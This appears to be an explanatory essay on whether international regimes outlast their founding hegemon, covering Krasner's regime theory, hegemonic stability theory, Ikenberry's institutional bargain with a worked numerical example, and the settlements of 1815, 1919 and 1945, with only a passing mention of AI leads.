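# Institutional bargains and whether international regimes outlast the dominance of their founders

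## What does it mean for a regime to outlast its founder's dominance?

At times in the last two centuries, one state has been so much stronger than the others that it could write many of the rules among them on trade, money, borders or the use of force. Britain held something like that position in the nineteenth century, and the United States held it after 1945. Such leads tend to shrink because other countries grow, so a dominant state may want to know whether it can leave behind rules that others will keep when it can no longer enforce them. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry has argued that it can, if it accepts limits on its own power in exchange. Policy writers now ask the same question about a country with a temporary lead in artificial intelligence, and some have proposed institutions to make use of such a lead. That country's rivals may be only months behind, so its rules would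 have to survive the loss of its lead very soon.

### Regimes, organisations and hegemons

Political scientists call a set of rules of this kind an international regime, which here does not mean a particular government. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in a given area, and this definition became standard. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions for states, and procedures are the accepted ways of making and carrying out collective choices.

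Road traffic has all four parts of a regime. Drivers believe that collisions happen when people cannot predict one another (a principle). They owe each other care and may expect it in return (a norm). They stop at red lights (a rule), and a legislature amends the traffic code by a known method (a procedure). Krasner remarked that most American drivers, outside New York City, would feel at least a twinge at running a red light at an empty junction. That sense of obligation matters because he did not count a pattern of behaviour as a regime if states follow it only while it suits them. He took an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the Korean War, the combatants observed restraints such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but they did so from short-term calculation, and in limited wars of that kind behaviour shifts as soon as interests and power do.

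An international organisation is more tangible than a regime because it has members, staff and a budget. It may administer a regime, and it can outlive the regime's original rules. The office that issues driving licences is the local equivalent. People could keep stopping at red lights if the office closed, and the office could keep issuing licences even if everyone ignored the lights.

A hegemon is a state that is able and willing to make and uphold the main rules among states. It is like the one large shop on a street of small ones that clears the snow from the whole pavement. Most of the street's customers are its own, so the work is worth the expense, and the small shops benefit for free. The large shop may stop because it has lost half its trade and can no longer afford the work, or it may stop even though it is still rich.

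### The theory that rules need a hegemon

Hegemonic stability theory is the view that open and orderly international regimes need a hegemon and weaken when it declines. The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the theory its name in 1980, although he did not accept it. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, credits the idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Krasner and Robert Gilpin.

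Kindleberger wanted to explain why the Depression of the 1930s was so deep and so long. He thought the world economy needed some country to keep its market open to goods that sellers could not sell elsewhere, to keep making long-term loans abroad when business was bad, and to supply cash in a panic. In 1931 no country supplied the cash when a banking crisis spread from Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, to Berlin and then to London and New York. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his verdict from 1973 that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." Kindleberger (1988), in *The 1930s and the 1980s*, recalled that the Bank of England thought Britain too weak to lend more to Central Europe, that the United States and France did not yet recognise their international responsibilities, and that the Bank for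 International Settlements was too new and too small to fill the gap.

As Cohen reconstructs the argument, it takes a single country to provide stability because stability is a public good. Nobody can shut a country out of its benefits, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the rest. Every state therefore has a reason to let others provide it, and they provide too little unless one state is large enough to gain from providing most of it itself. Kindleberger saw this dominant state as fairly benevolent, while Krasner and Gilpin thought it makes rules for its own benefit and uses both rewards and threats to get others to accept them.

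Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, worked this out for trade. A very large and advanced economy gains income from open trade, and it grows faster while its technological lead is increasing. It also gains political power, because it can threaten to stop trading. It would suffer least if trade stopped, since trade is a small part of its economy and its workers move easily between industries. Small states want openness anyway, because they gain so much from it. Medium-sized states are harder to predict, but the hegemon can influence them by offering access to its market or by competing ruinously with them in other countries' markets.

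Krasner then compared the distribution of economic power since 1820 with three measures of openness: tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs. His theory fitted three of six periods. Trade opened from 1820 to 1879 as Britain rose, closed modestly from 1880 to 1900 as Britain declined, and opened again from 1945 to 1960 under American dominance. The other three periods did not fit. Trade opened from 1900 to 1913, when Britain was well into its decline; its share of world trade fell from 2.22 times that of the next largest trader in 1880 to 1.20 times in 1913. Trade closed between the wars, although the United States had become the world's leading economy, and kept opening after 1960 while the American lead narrowed.

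Krasner called the pattern "out of phase" and explained the delay by domestic politics. Free trade had enriched Britain's exporters and the financiers of the City of London, who then resisted change. A century of protection had likewise enriched American industries that competed with imports, and they resisted change too. He concluded that policies continue until a crisis makes them unworkable. The three periods that do not fit his theory are the more useful half of his evidence on whether rules can outlast power. In two of them, trade stayed open after the state that sponsored openness had begun to weaken, and in the third, a state able to lead did not do so.

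Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, offered the most general version. The strongest states set up an international order to serve their interests, usually in the settlement after a great war. States then grow at different rates, but the rules, the division of territory and the ranking of prestige stay roughly the same, so for a time they still favour a state that is no longer strong enough to impose them. *Hegemonic War and International Change* (1981), the book's fifth chapter, describes how pressure builds as the order becomes harder for the old leader to uphold and easier for rising states to challenge. Peaceful adjustment is possible, but in Gilpin's reading of history the main mechanism has been war, followed by a settlement that fits the new distribution of power. He presented this as a plausible account drawn from history and said that he had not tested it as a set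 of hypotheses.

The theory predicts that rules decay when the hegemon declines. It allows a lag but puts few limits on how long it can be. Krasner noticed that two mechanisms could produce the decay. On one account, the hegemon stops providing the shared benefits and no other state takes over. On the other, weaker states obeyed only because the hegemon could reward or punish them, and they stop when it no longer can.

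The remedy for a weakening regime depends on whether its founder has stopped paying for it or can no longer coerce other states. If the problem is money, other states might pay instead. Arthur Stein, one of the contributors Krasner was introducing, expected small states to start paying once they saw that they could no longer free-ride, and thought the regime might even get stronger. If the problem is lost coercion, money will not help much, and the rules will last only if the states that once obeyed under pressure have come to think them legitimate, or at least to follow them from habit. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) replied to hegemonic stability theory by arguing that existing regimes are easier to maintain than to create.

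### A founder that cannot and a founder that will not

Kindleberger's line about 1929 describes two failures that much of the later argument about American power conflates. Relative decline is a fall in a state's share of power or output. It can happen to a country that grows richer every year if other countries grow faster. Founder defection is a founder's refusal to keep or fund the rules although it still has the power to do so.

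Relative decline left interwar Britain unable to maintain the trading order it had founded. The United States had the means. On Krasner's figures, its economy in 1928 was more than three times the size of the next largest, yet it raised its tariffs in 1922 and again, steeply, in 1930. Strictly speaking, this was not a founder's defection, because the trading order was Britain's. The United States was, however, a founder of the League of Nations, which was President Woodrow Wilson's project, and the Senate refused to let the country join.

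A founder can also lose power and become less willing to lead at the same time. Keohane wrote in 1984 that the United States had fewer material advantages than in the 1950s and, "equally important", that it was less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. *League of Nations Redux?* (Patrick 2025) describes a much sharper version. Power has spread to China and a range of middle powers, and American dominance is well below its level of the late 1940s. The country remains mighty, but its policy changed abruptly in 2025. By that September, Patrick reports, the Trump administration had quit the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization and had proposed cutting support for the United Nations and other international organisations by 87 percent. The spread of power explains why the United States might have wanted to share the burden of leadership, but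 it does not by itself explain a refusal to lead.

A regime might easily survive its founder's decline but not its defection, or the reverse, so evidence about one transfers poorly to the other. A founder in relative decline usually still wants its rules and may give up votes or privileges to preserve them, but it lacks the strength to enforce them. A founder that defects still has the strength to obstruct. Patrick notes that the United States has withheld money from peacekeeping and used its vetoes in the Security Council, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. A defecting founder could also change its mind after an election, but a country in decline cannot recover its share of world output that way.

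In practice, it is hard to separate a loss of capability from a loss of willingness. Gilpin assumed that the cost of defending an order tends to rise faster than the capacity to pay for it, and a government in that position may well decide that the order is no longer worth having. Governments also claim they cannot afford to act when they are merely unwilling. The best way to avoid confusing the two is to measure them separately. Capability can be measured by shares of output, trade and military strength, and willingness by what the state does, such as whether it pays its dues, ratifies the agreements it has signed and obeys rulings that go against it.

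### Four outcomes

Once a founder has weakened or walked away, four things can happen to what it built.

| Outcome | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| Kept as it was | The principles, norms and main rules stay the same, and members obey them even where breaking them would pay. |
| Adapted | Members change rules, voting shares or procedures, but the principles and norms behind them hold, and members use the new rules. |
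| Hollowed out | The organisation keeps its legal existence and may go on meeting, but members take important business elsewhere and ignore its decisions at little cost. |
| Ended | Members dissolve the arrangement, leave it, or openly adopt principles and norms that contradict it. |

The scheme relies on Krasner's 1982 distinctions. He called a change in rules and procedures a change within a regime, and a change in principles and norms a change of the regime itself. In his terms, a regime weakens when its parts no longer fit together or when practice drifts from them. His example was the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats and governments that bug embassies weaken that regime, but by acting in secret they in effect admit that the norm still holds. Groups acting with the Iranian government's approval challenged the norm openly when they seized American diplomats.

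Hollowing out is similar to Krasner's weakening but applies to an organisation, which loses its function while continuing to exist legally. A regime and its organisation can therefore fare differently. An organisation may take on new work after its original rules are gone, and states may keep following rules whose secretariat has become irrelevant.

Observers will not always agree on whether a change is within a regime or of the regime itself. In the 1970s the rich countries gave developing countries special trade preferences, which broke the basic norm that every member should receive equal treatment. Northern governments presented the preferences as a temporary exception within the regime, while speakers for the developing countries saw a new principle, redistribution, and so a change of the regime. Krasner conceded that such judgements are never easy, since they depend on what states mean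 by their actions and on what others will accept.

### What counts as survival

An organisation's continued existence is weak evidence that its regime has survived. Germany and Japan left the League of Nations in 1933, and Italy left in 1937. On Patrick's account, the League stood aside while Germany and Italy intervened in the Spanish Civil War and while Hitler dismembered Czechoslovakia. Yet in December 1939, with Europe already at war, it could still expel the Soviet Union for attacking Finland, and a count of surviving international organisations that month would have included it. Patrick writes that it "lingered on in irrelevance". Signs of this were visible well before the end, as the League had come to be used for minor crises while the great powers dealt with serious ones elsewhere.

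Compliance can also mislead, because if a rule requires only what states would have done anyway, its survival doesn't show that the rule influenced them. Susan Strange, the sharpest critic in the volume that Krasner edited, thought this was true of regimes in general and that they collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived interests shift. We can answer her by looking for cases in which a member kept a rule even though it would have gained by breaking it and could have got away with it.

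A fair test also needs a founder that has lost its dominance, and the main debate over hegemonic stability theory mostly lacked one. Through the 1970s and 1980s, scholars argued over why the post-war economic institutions had survived America's decline. Cohen later judged that power had shifted much less than the theory assumed, so that in empirical terms the debate was over "a nonissue". Krasner's figures are compatible with that judgement. Between 1960 and the early 1970s, American income per head fell from about twice that of the next richest major economy to 1.3 times, and the country's share of world trade fell from just over twice the next largest to 1.18 times. The United States still led on both measures. The institutions' survival through a decline of that size does not refute the theory, and it gives only modest support to the idea that rules can survive without a hegemon.

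Whether a regime has outlasted its founder's dominance also depends on when it is judged, because it may collapse long after the founder declines. Krasner dates Britain's peak to about 1880, and by 1960 its economy was roughly a seventh the size of America's, a clear loss of dominance. Britain still held to free trade until it raised tariffs in 1931 and gave the policy up for good at the Ottawa conference of 1932, half a century after the peak. An observer in 1910 would have seen trade growing again and London still at the centre of the monetary system, and could reasonably have reported that the open order had survived its founder's decline. Krasner attributes the order's final collapse to two later events, the First World War and the Depression.

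## Why would a dominant state bind itself to rules?

Britain built few formal institutions around its open trading order. After 1945 the United States built many, including the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), although it was further ahead of its partners than Britain had been after the Napoleonic wars. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks why either side would agree to such institutions. A state at the height of its power seems to have the least need to accept limits. Weaker states risk domination if they tie themselves to it, and if they expect it to decline, they might prefer to wait for better terms. He argues that the two sides strike an institutional bargain, in which the dominant state accepts limits on its power and weaker states accept lasting rules that favour it.

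### The bargain

A major war destroys the old rules and leaves the winner with what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power. The winner can dominate other states by using its strength to prevail in each dispute over who gets what, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they accept willingly. They will accept such an order only if they believe the winner will neither dominate nor abandon them. The winner's promise alone is poor evidence of this, because it is strong enough to do either.

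Self-binding makes a dominant state's promise of restraint more believable. The state accepts rules that make it harder to dominate or abandon its partners, which Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint". It might join an alliance with shared planning, for example, or agree to take trade disputes to a panel. Such commitments are more convincing than good behavior alone because the state can't abandon them without consequences.

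Rules that bind a dominant state lower what Ikenberry calls the returns to power. In a constitutional democracy, for example, the party that wins an election takes over the government, but it may not use the army against the losers or the tax authorities to ruin them. The losers accept defeat because it is limited and perhaps temporary, so both parties keep following the rules. No court or police force guarantees such limits between states, and in *America Unrivaled*, Ikenberry (2002) concedes that they are never as clear or as certain as in a democracy. He claims only that institutions can make it harder for a strong state to turn a momentary advantage into a permanent one.

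The same chapter gives two reasons why a hegemon would want this. The first is that a hegemon that expects its power to fade can give up some freedom now in exchange for rules that protect its interests later. This works only if the rules outlast its power, so it depends on lock-in, a condition in which members would lose more by leaving or replacing an arrangement than by keeping it, even if they would have chosen a different one. Ikenberry adds that a hegemon that expects to stay dominant lacks this motive. The second reason applies even to a hegemon that never declines. Rewarding, threatening and punishing other states takes resources, and a hegemon has to do less of it if those states accept the order as their own.

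Every state would prefer to stay free of rules that bind all the others. Ikenberry's *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (September 2003) describes the negotiation over rules as a trade in policy autonomy, in which each state gives up some freedom of action to get the others to give up some of theirs. A strong state will accept limits on itself only if the other states' behaviour matters to it and it thinks the rules will actually constrain them.

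### The power gap and democracy

The size of the power gap after a war is one of two variables that determine how extensive the bargain can be. A wide gap lets the leader give up some immediate gains in return for rules that favour it later. It also gives weaker states more to fear, and so more reason to want limits on the leader. Ikenberry thinks this is partly why the settlement of 1945 was more extensive than those of 1815 and 1919.

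East Asia fits this badly. American dominance there after 1945 was extreme, yet the United States signed separate pacts with Japan, South Korea and others and built nothing like NATO. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein, whom Ikenberry quotes, thought the United States was so dominant there that it had no interest in institutions that would constrain it. Ikenberry adds that the United States wanted less from the region. In Europe it hoped to unite the states, support centrist democratic governments and hold back communism, and it could not do all that by force. So the effect of the power gap seems to depend on what the leader needs from other states, since a very strong state that needs little from them has no reason to accept limits in exchange for their consent.

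How long the leader expects the gap to last also matters. According to Harvard Magazine (2004), the United States seemed to decline after Vietnam and in the 1980s, then unexpectedly found itself without a serious military challenger, and then turned away from the multilateral policies of the late 1940s. A leader acting on the investment motive would do this once it no longer expected to decline. Ikenberry, however, expected American dominance to make rule-based agreements more attractive to Washington, which is hard to reconcile with his own remark that a hegemon confident of its future has no need to conserve its power.

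The second variable is whether the states are democracies. A large democracy makes policy slowly and mostly in public, while opposition parties and the press test whether its commitments are genuine, so partners can see a change of policy coming. Partners also get what Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities", meaning chances to press their interests while a decision is still open. European and Japanese governments and companies, for example, have many representatives in Washington. A partner that can influence decisions has less reason to leave or to form a rival coalition. A tsar who runs foreign policy personally offers neither advantage, and Ikenberry gives this as part of his explanation for the limits of the 1815 settlement.

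He gives an example from trade. Between 1993 and 1995 the Clinton administration tried to commit Japan to numerical targets for imports and threatened sanctions to get American cars into its market. The Soviet Union had collapsed and Japan's economy was in a slump, so American leverage should have been greater than before. But Japan largely resisted, with help from European protests. The case fits the theory, though Japan was still one of the world's largest economies and might have held out anyway.

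Democracy is also an imperfect guarantee, because voters can elect a government that rejects the bargain. Transparency would then give the partners some warning but would not protect them. Ikenberry, by contrast, treated elections as a safeguard and expected them to correct a costly unilateral policy before long.

### The bargain in numbers

To see what the bargain requires, suppose the leader is strong in the first of two periods and weaker in the second, with 100 units of benefit to share in each. Without a bargain, coercion and resistance use up 10 units in each period.

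| | Leader now | Others now | Leader later | Others later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Bargain | 55 | 45 | 42 | 58 |

The leader gives up 5 units now and gets 12 more later. Let *d* be today's value of one later unit, so that *d* = 1 means a state cares equally about both periods and *d* = 0 means it ignores the later one. The leader gains if 12*d* is greater than 5, which means *d* must be above 5/12, or about 0.42. The other states get 15 more units now and give up 2 later. Their net gain, 15 − 2*d*, is positive for every *d* from 0 to 1, so they benefit however heavily they discount the future.

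Ikenberry calls the difference in time horizons crucial. Weak states that are rebuilding after a war need gains today, while the hegemon can wait. The bargain in the table works without this difference, because it saves 10 units in each period and both sides can share them. Suppose instead that the bargain saves nothing. Without it, the leader gets 60 now and 40 later, while the others get 40 now and 60 later. With it, the leader gets 55 now and 50 later, while the others get 45 now and 50 later. The leader gives up 5 now for 10 later, so it gains only if its *d* is above 1/2. The others give up 10 later for 5 now, so they gain only if their *d* is below 1/2. They can agree only if the leader is the more patient side. A bargain that reduces conflict is therefore much easier to reach than one that only moves benefits from one period to another.

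Keeping the bargain is harder than signing it. In the first period the leader could take 60 instead of 55, gaining 5 units by breaking the deal. In the later period the others could take 60 instead of 58, gaining 2. The penalty for breaking the deal must therefore be at least 5 for the leader in the first period and at least 2 for the others in the later period.

A bargain is possible only if lock-in binds both sides. If the others can break the deal freely, the leader can foresee getting only 30 later whatever it does, so it has no reason to give up 5 now. If the leader can break the deal freely, the others can foresee getting only 30 now, so they have no reason to commit themselves for later.

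The leader's own incentives may partly hold it to the bargain. If breaking its word ends the whole bargain, it loses 12 units later, which deters it as long as its *d* is above 5/12. The other states are tempted to break the deal in the last period, when they have no future reward to lose, so something else must deter them, such as the difficulty of building a replacement. Ikenberry expects that difficulty to grow as more people and organisations come to depend on the existing rules. Real states never reach a last period, so the difference between the leader and the others is smaller in practice. Still, most of the dispute over binding is about whether institutions can constrain the hegemon, whereas a regime that is to outlast its founder's dominance must also constrain the states that catch up.

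### Why weak states might not wait

If the leader is going to decline, weak states could refuse its terms and negotiate later. In the example, they would lose by waiting. Without a bargain, they get 15 fewer units now and 2 more later. If they strike a new bargain in the later period and keep the whole saving for themselves, the leader would accept 30 and they would get 70. That is 12 more than the original bargain gives them in that period, which still doesn't make up for the 15 they lost.

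Ikenberry makes the same argument in words. Without rules, the hegemon wins because it is stronger, and a country struggling to rebuild can't easily accept losses now for gains later. An agreement also lets weak states spend less on preparing for domination or abandonment.

The arithmetic assumes that the two periods matter about equally. If everyone expects the leader's dominance to last five years and the period after it to last twenty, the later period counts for more and *d* can be greater than 1. Waiting for the best possible later bargain is worthwhile once 12*d* exceeds 15, that is, when *d* is above 1.25. A leader that expects its dominance to be brief is therefore especially keen to sign, while the others have the most reason to stall. Ikenberry's main cases provide little evidence on this, because states that had just come through a great war were in a poor position to wait.

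### Whether institutions can hold a hegemon

The political scientist Randall Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central mechanism, that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. He argued that a powerful state cannot bind itself when the stakes are high enough, and pointed out that the United States had often ignored its allies. President Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956. The Kennedy administration overrode allied objections to adopt "flexible response", a strategy of meeting a Soviet attack with graded force rather than immediate nuclear retaliation. President Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan.

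The leader's temptation can rise above the 5 in the example. A leader that loses 10 by breaking a rule will keep it in an ordinary year, but not in a crisis when it gains 40 by breaking it, which is when weak states most need protection. Schweller's three cases are not equally strong evidence. At Suez the United States put financial pressure on Britain to withdraw, which comes close to the domination that allies feared. In the other two cases it disregarded its allies' wishes but neither coerced nor abandoned them.

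The treatment of West Germany after 1945 is stronger evidence for his view. Britain and France did not trust a purely European institution to restrain a recovered Germany, and also wanted American power in Europe. Ikenberry can cite the German politician Karsten Voigt, quoted in *America Unrivaled*, who said Germany wanted a structure that obliged it to consider its neighbours' interests. Both may be right, since the institutions could reassure Germany's neighbours partly because American troops backed them.

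Ikenberry conceded in 2003 that the actual restraints on American policy after 1945 were minimal, and that the main agreements came with escape clauses, weighted votes and vetoes. He saw the Iraq war of that year as a test. Several governments tried to use the UN Security Council to restrain the United States, but the Bush administration invaded without the Council's explicit authorisation. Ikenberry took the administration's decision to go to the Council in September 2002 as a sign that it saw disadvantages in acting alone. He also noted that it justified the war by existing UN resolutions rather than by its own new doctrine of preventive force.

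The rules probably affected how the United States went about the war and what it said in public. But a weak state that fears a strong one cares mainly about whether it will be invaded, and the rules did not prevent the invasion. Ikenberry himself wrote that such pressures can fail to restrain a president and advisers who are utterly determined, which is close to Schweller's position.

### Joining because exclusion is worse

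In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber offered a different explanation of why weaker states consent. He argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can set up an institution without the others and so remove the status quo that the others preferred. States outside must then choose between joining and being left behind. They may join willingly and still wish the institution had never existed. In one of his cases, the North American Free Trade Agreement, Mexico stood to lose trade and investment by staying out once the United States and Canada had their own free trade deal, so it asked to join. Nobody had to threaten Mexico, and its decision didn't depend on trusting American restraint.

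Suppose a state used to get 50 units. A group of other states then forms an institution that gives it 45 if it joins and 30 if it does not. The state joins, and an observer who sees only the choice between 45 and 30 will conclude that it gained 15, when it lost 5 compared with what it had before. The two-period example has the same problem. It takes as given that the others get 30 units without a bargain, but the leader may have put them in that position.

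Ikenberry's history of the 1940s contains evidence for both readings. The United States used its 1946 loan to Britain to extract concessions on economic policy. Yet it moved a long way from its original plans for free trade to meet European fears of depression. European governments also sought its security commitment because they worried more about abandonment than domination. If the United States could have gone ahead without the Europeans, it would have had less reason to compromise.

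A state's reason for joining a regime affects how long the regime lasts. A member's outside option is what it can get by leaving or by using a rival institution. A state that joined only because exclusion was worse has a reason to leave as soon as its outside option improves. A state that values the limits on the leader may stay somewhat longer, at least while the leader is still strong enough to frighten it. Members' motives cannot be inferred from their signatures alone, so their behavior once they have an alternative is better evidence.

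### Ikenberry's later reflections

In 2003 Ikenberry predicted that, if he was right about the post-war order, "a basic turn away from multilateralism should not occur." He distinguished rejecting particular treaties, as the Bush administration had done with the Kyoto Protocol and the International Criminal Court, from abandoning the foundations of the order. The number of multilateral treaties in force for the United States had risen from about 150 in 1950 to 400 in 1980 and close to 600 in 2000, and he saw no sign of a retreat from the basic commitments on trade and security.

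Fifteen years later the prediction looked doubtful. Ikenberry (2018), in *The end of liberal international order?*, wrote that the United States had elected a president actively hostile to liberal internationalism for the first time since the 1930s. He blamed the order's troubles on its own success, because after the Cold War it had taken in many states with more varied aims, which undermined the bargains made among a smaller group of Western allies. He thought America's role in organising the order was weakening but the idea of an open and loosely rule-based order would survive. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisited the book's arguments in light of the Iraq war, China's rise and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the order. He conceded that his early claims about continuity after 1989 had been too strong.

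The two-period example suggests that the problem is more than overstatement. The leader is tempted to break the bargain while it is still dominant. Later it gets 42 units under the bargain and only 30 without it, so a founder in relative decline should defend the rules against rising states that want to revise them. In 2025 the United States was instead pulling out of agreements and organisations that most of its partners wanted to keep.

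In the example, a founder can defect if it is still strong enough to be in the first period and a new government cares less about the future. At *d* = 0.3, the 12 later units are worth only 3.6 today, less than the 5 that the leader can take at once. A government might also defect because it does not expect the country to decline, or because it expects the other states to break the rules anyway. These reasons all depend on what a particular government believes and wants. Neither of Ikenberry's two variables, the size of the power gap and whether the states are democracies, can predict when a democracy will elect such a government.

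## What do the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 show?

Ikenberry tests his theory on the settlements that followed the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He expects the most extensive institutions where the winner's lead in power is widest and the states are democracies. We can also use these cases to see whether such arrangements last, as long as we track how the founder's power changed afterward.

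### 1815: Britain and the Concert of Europe

Britain was the richest power in 1815, but it was not far stronger than the others. Kyle Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, ranks it first in wealth and usable resources and Russia first in potential power. Much of what Britain could offer lay overseas. It had conquered French, Dutch and Danish colonies during the wars and gave many of them back.

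Its foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, also offered to keep Britain involved in the continent's affairs. In the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to make peace with France only as a group and to keep their alliance for at least 20 years, longer than any state had promised before. They renewed the alliance in November 1815 as the Quadruple Alliance and agreed to meet periodically. The Concert of Europe grew out of these treaties. Its central rule was that no great power would change Europe's borders without consulting the others. It had no staff and almost no written procedures. In 1818 the four allies admitted France, which they had defeated three years earlier.

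The others accepted limits too. Russia repeatedly refrained from exploiting the decline of the Ottoman Empire, and Britain accepted a neutral Netherlands that it could have made a satellite.

The powers also discussed a more ambitious commitment, a general guarantee under which they would have jointly protected the whole settlement, but it failed. Ikenberry thinks it failed mainly because undemocratic states could not make binding promises. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna, Congress of*, the guarantee depended on the Ottomans letting Britain, France and Austria mediate their disputes with Russia, which the Ottomans refused to do. J. M. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, adds that nineteenth-century European statesmen were often exasperated because parliamentary governments in England could not commit their successors. If so, the state with the strongest parliament was the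 hardest to bind, which is the opposite of what Ikenberry's theory predicts.

Britain and its partners soon disagreed about what they had signed. When revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples in 1820, the Austrian foreign minister, Prince Metternich, wanted the alliance to act against them. In a paper that May, reprinted in *British Foreign Policy 1815-65*, Castlereagh had already set out the British view that the allies had united to free Europe from French military rule and had never intended "an Union for the Government of the World". Austria, Russia and Prussia nevertheless declared at Troppau that a state whose revolution threatened others would lose its place in the alliance, and that they might bring it back by force. Castlereagh accepted that a great power might intervene in its own sphere, as Austria soon did in Naples, but he rejected a general right to suppress revolutions. In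 January 1821, according to Hansard's *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*, he warned British diplomats that the three courts' account could give "very erroneous impressions" of Britain's position.

Some historians date the Concert's end to this quarrel, which would mean it lasted less than ten years. Others extend it to 1914 because ambassadors of the great powers kept meeting and settling disputes. Lascurettes dates its end to the period between the revolutions of 1848 and the close of the Crimean War in 1856. By then the founders had gone, and their successors had to answer to publics that disliked compromises with foreign regimes. He regards the war, in which Britain and France fought Russia, mainly as a symptom. His dating fits the record of borders, which changed very little before 1853. Roberts thinks the Concert worked for longer, since it managed the Ottoman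 question for about half a century without a major war. That is generous, because the Crimean War began over this question.

British decline explains little about the Concert's end, whichever of these dates is used. Krasner put Britain's peak at about 1880, so Britain was still growing stronger relative to its rivals in the 1820s and 1850s. The decline overlaps with the Concert only if the Concert lasted until 1914, and by 1871 it had already failed to prevent the Crimean, Austro-Prussian and Franco-Prussian wars.

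The quarrel of 1820 looks more like a partial defection by a founder. Britain was as strong as ever but wanted no part in what its partners were making of the alliance. By Lascurettes's account, the Concert kept working for nearly another thirty years. For example, the powers negotiated Belgium's independence in the early 1830s, although the eastern monarchies had at first opposed it. The powers still agreed on keeping peace among themselves, and the Concert's loose rules let them leave the question of revolutions unresolved.

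### 1919: the League without its sponsor

The United States emerged from the First World War with by far the largest economy, but Roberts points out that demobilisation ended its military power almost immediately, when the peace talks had hardly begun.

President Wilson offered a security commitment in Article 10 of the Covenant, the League's charter, which obliged members to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside attack. European leaders, who worried about both American domination and American abandonment, wanted such a commitment, but the US Senate blocked it.

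On 19 March 1919 Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, debated the Covenant in Boston with A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard. More than 72,000 people applied for tickets, according to the Harvard Gazette (2004). As Patrick recounts, Lodge read Article 10 as an automatic promise to defend any threatened member, by force if necessary. Lowell answered that the United States would have no legal duty to enforce League decisions and would have a veto on the League's Council. Though this might reassure a senator, it would have worried a French minister. If the United States could always decline to act, it was giving up very little, and its guarantee was worth less to the countries that needed it.

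The two men held similar positions. The Evening Public Ledger (1919) reported the next day that Lodge would support the League if its supporters amended the draft, and that Lowell also wanted clearer wording. Calvin Coolidge, then governor of Massachusetts, who had presided, told an interviewer that there seemed to be "very little disagreement" (Coolidge Foundation, *Interview with Governor Coolidge regarding Lodge-Lowell Debate*, 1919).

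Lodge later proposed a list of reservations to the treaty. One of them, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, would have freed the United States from any League decision in which a member and its dominions, as in the British Empire, had together cast more than one vote. Patrick believes that two-thirds of the senators, the majority a treaty needs, would have consented if Wilson had accepted some of Lodge's changes, especially to Article 10. Wilson refused, and the Senate rejected the Covenant for the last time in March 1920.

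By then the League had started work. At the Council's first meeting, in Paris that January, the French hosts set out an empty chair for the United States. France tried to strengthen the League's guarantees, notably in the Geneva Protocol of 1924, but Britain blocked the plan, fearing it would make the League collapse. The League settled a crisis between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925, but it failed when Japan took Manchuria in 1931 and when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

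Patrick considers America's absence the League's worst handicap, since it left Britain and France to face Germany, Italy and Japan alone. American membership would have brought money and ships, but it would not have removed the unanimity rule, which let an aggressor block action against itself. Lowell had presented that rule to Americans as a safeguard.

Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919 and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a president's stubbornness can explain a failure, a president's tact might explain the success of 1945, which would then also be weaker evidence for the theory. The need for a two-thirds vote is also a permanent part of the American constitution rather than a result of Wilson's personality, and it belongs to the same open politics that, in Ikenberry's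 view, makes a democracy's promises believable. The European governments did at least get a warning, because Lodge had objected publicly a year before the final vote.

The League therefore lost a founder at the very start. The United States, its strongest potential member, had the means to support it but stayed out, and the remaining members did not make the security guarantee work on their own.

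### 1945: a wider lead and many more institutions

America's lead after the Second World War was much larger than its lead in 1919. By Krasner's figures, it was still about two to one in 1960, in both income per head and trade, and it was presumably wider in 1945, when much of Europe and Japan were in ruins. But Roberts notes that the United States could not counter the Red Army's control of Eastern Europe.

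Within its sphere of influence, the United States built institutions on a scale that no earlier victor had attempted. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO, a security treaty with Japan and other alliances in Asia. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing *After Victory*, says this produced two orders. One used military and economic power to contain the communist states. The other tied the United States to Japan and the European democracies through shared rules for trade, money and settling disputes.

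America gave up less than this list suggests, since it kept vetoes, weighted votes and escape clauses. Its partners got limits on American power, but also a reason to expect that America would stay. European governments had wanted that in 1919 and had not got it. In 1945 they were much weaker and needed American money as well as protection, so they were even keener to bind the United States to their economies and their defence.

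Most of these bodies still exist eight decades later. In 2025, when the United States was withdrawing from several international agreements and agencies, Patrick did not expect it to leave the World Bank or the IMF, or to leave the UN entirely. These institutions have lasted much longer than those of the other two settlements, but there are other ways to explain their survival.

### A common enemy

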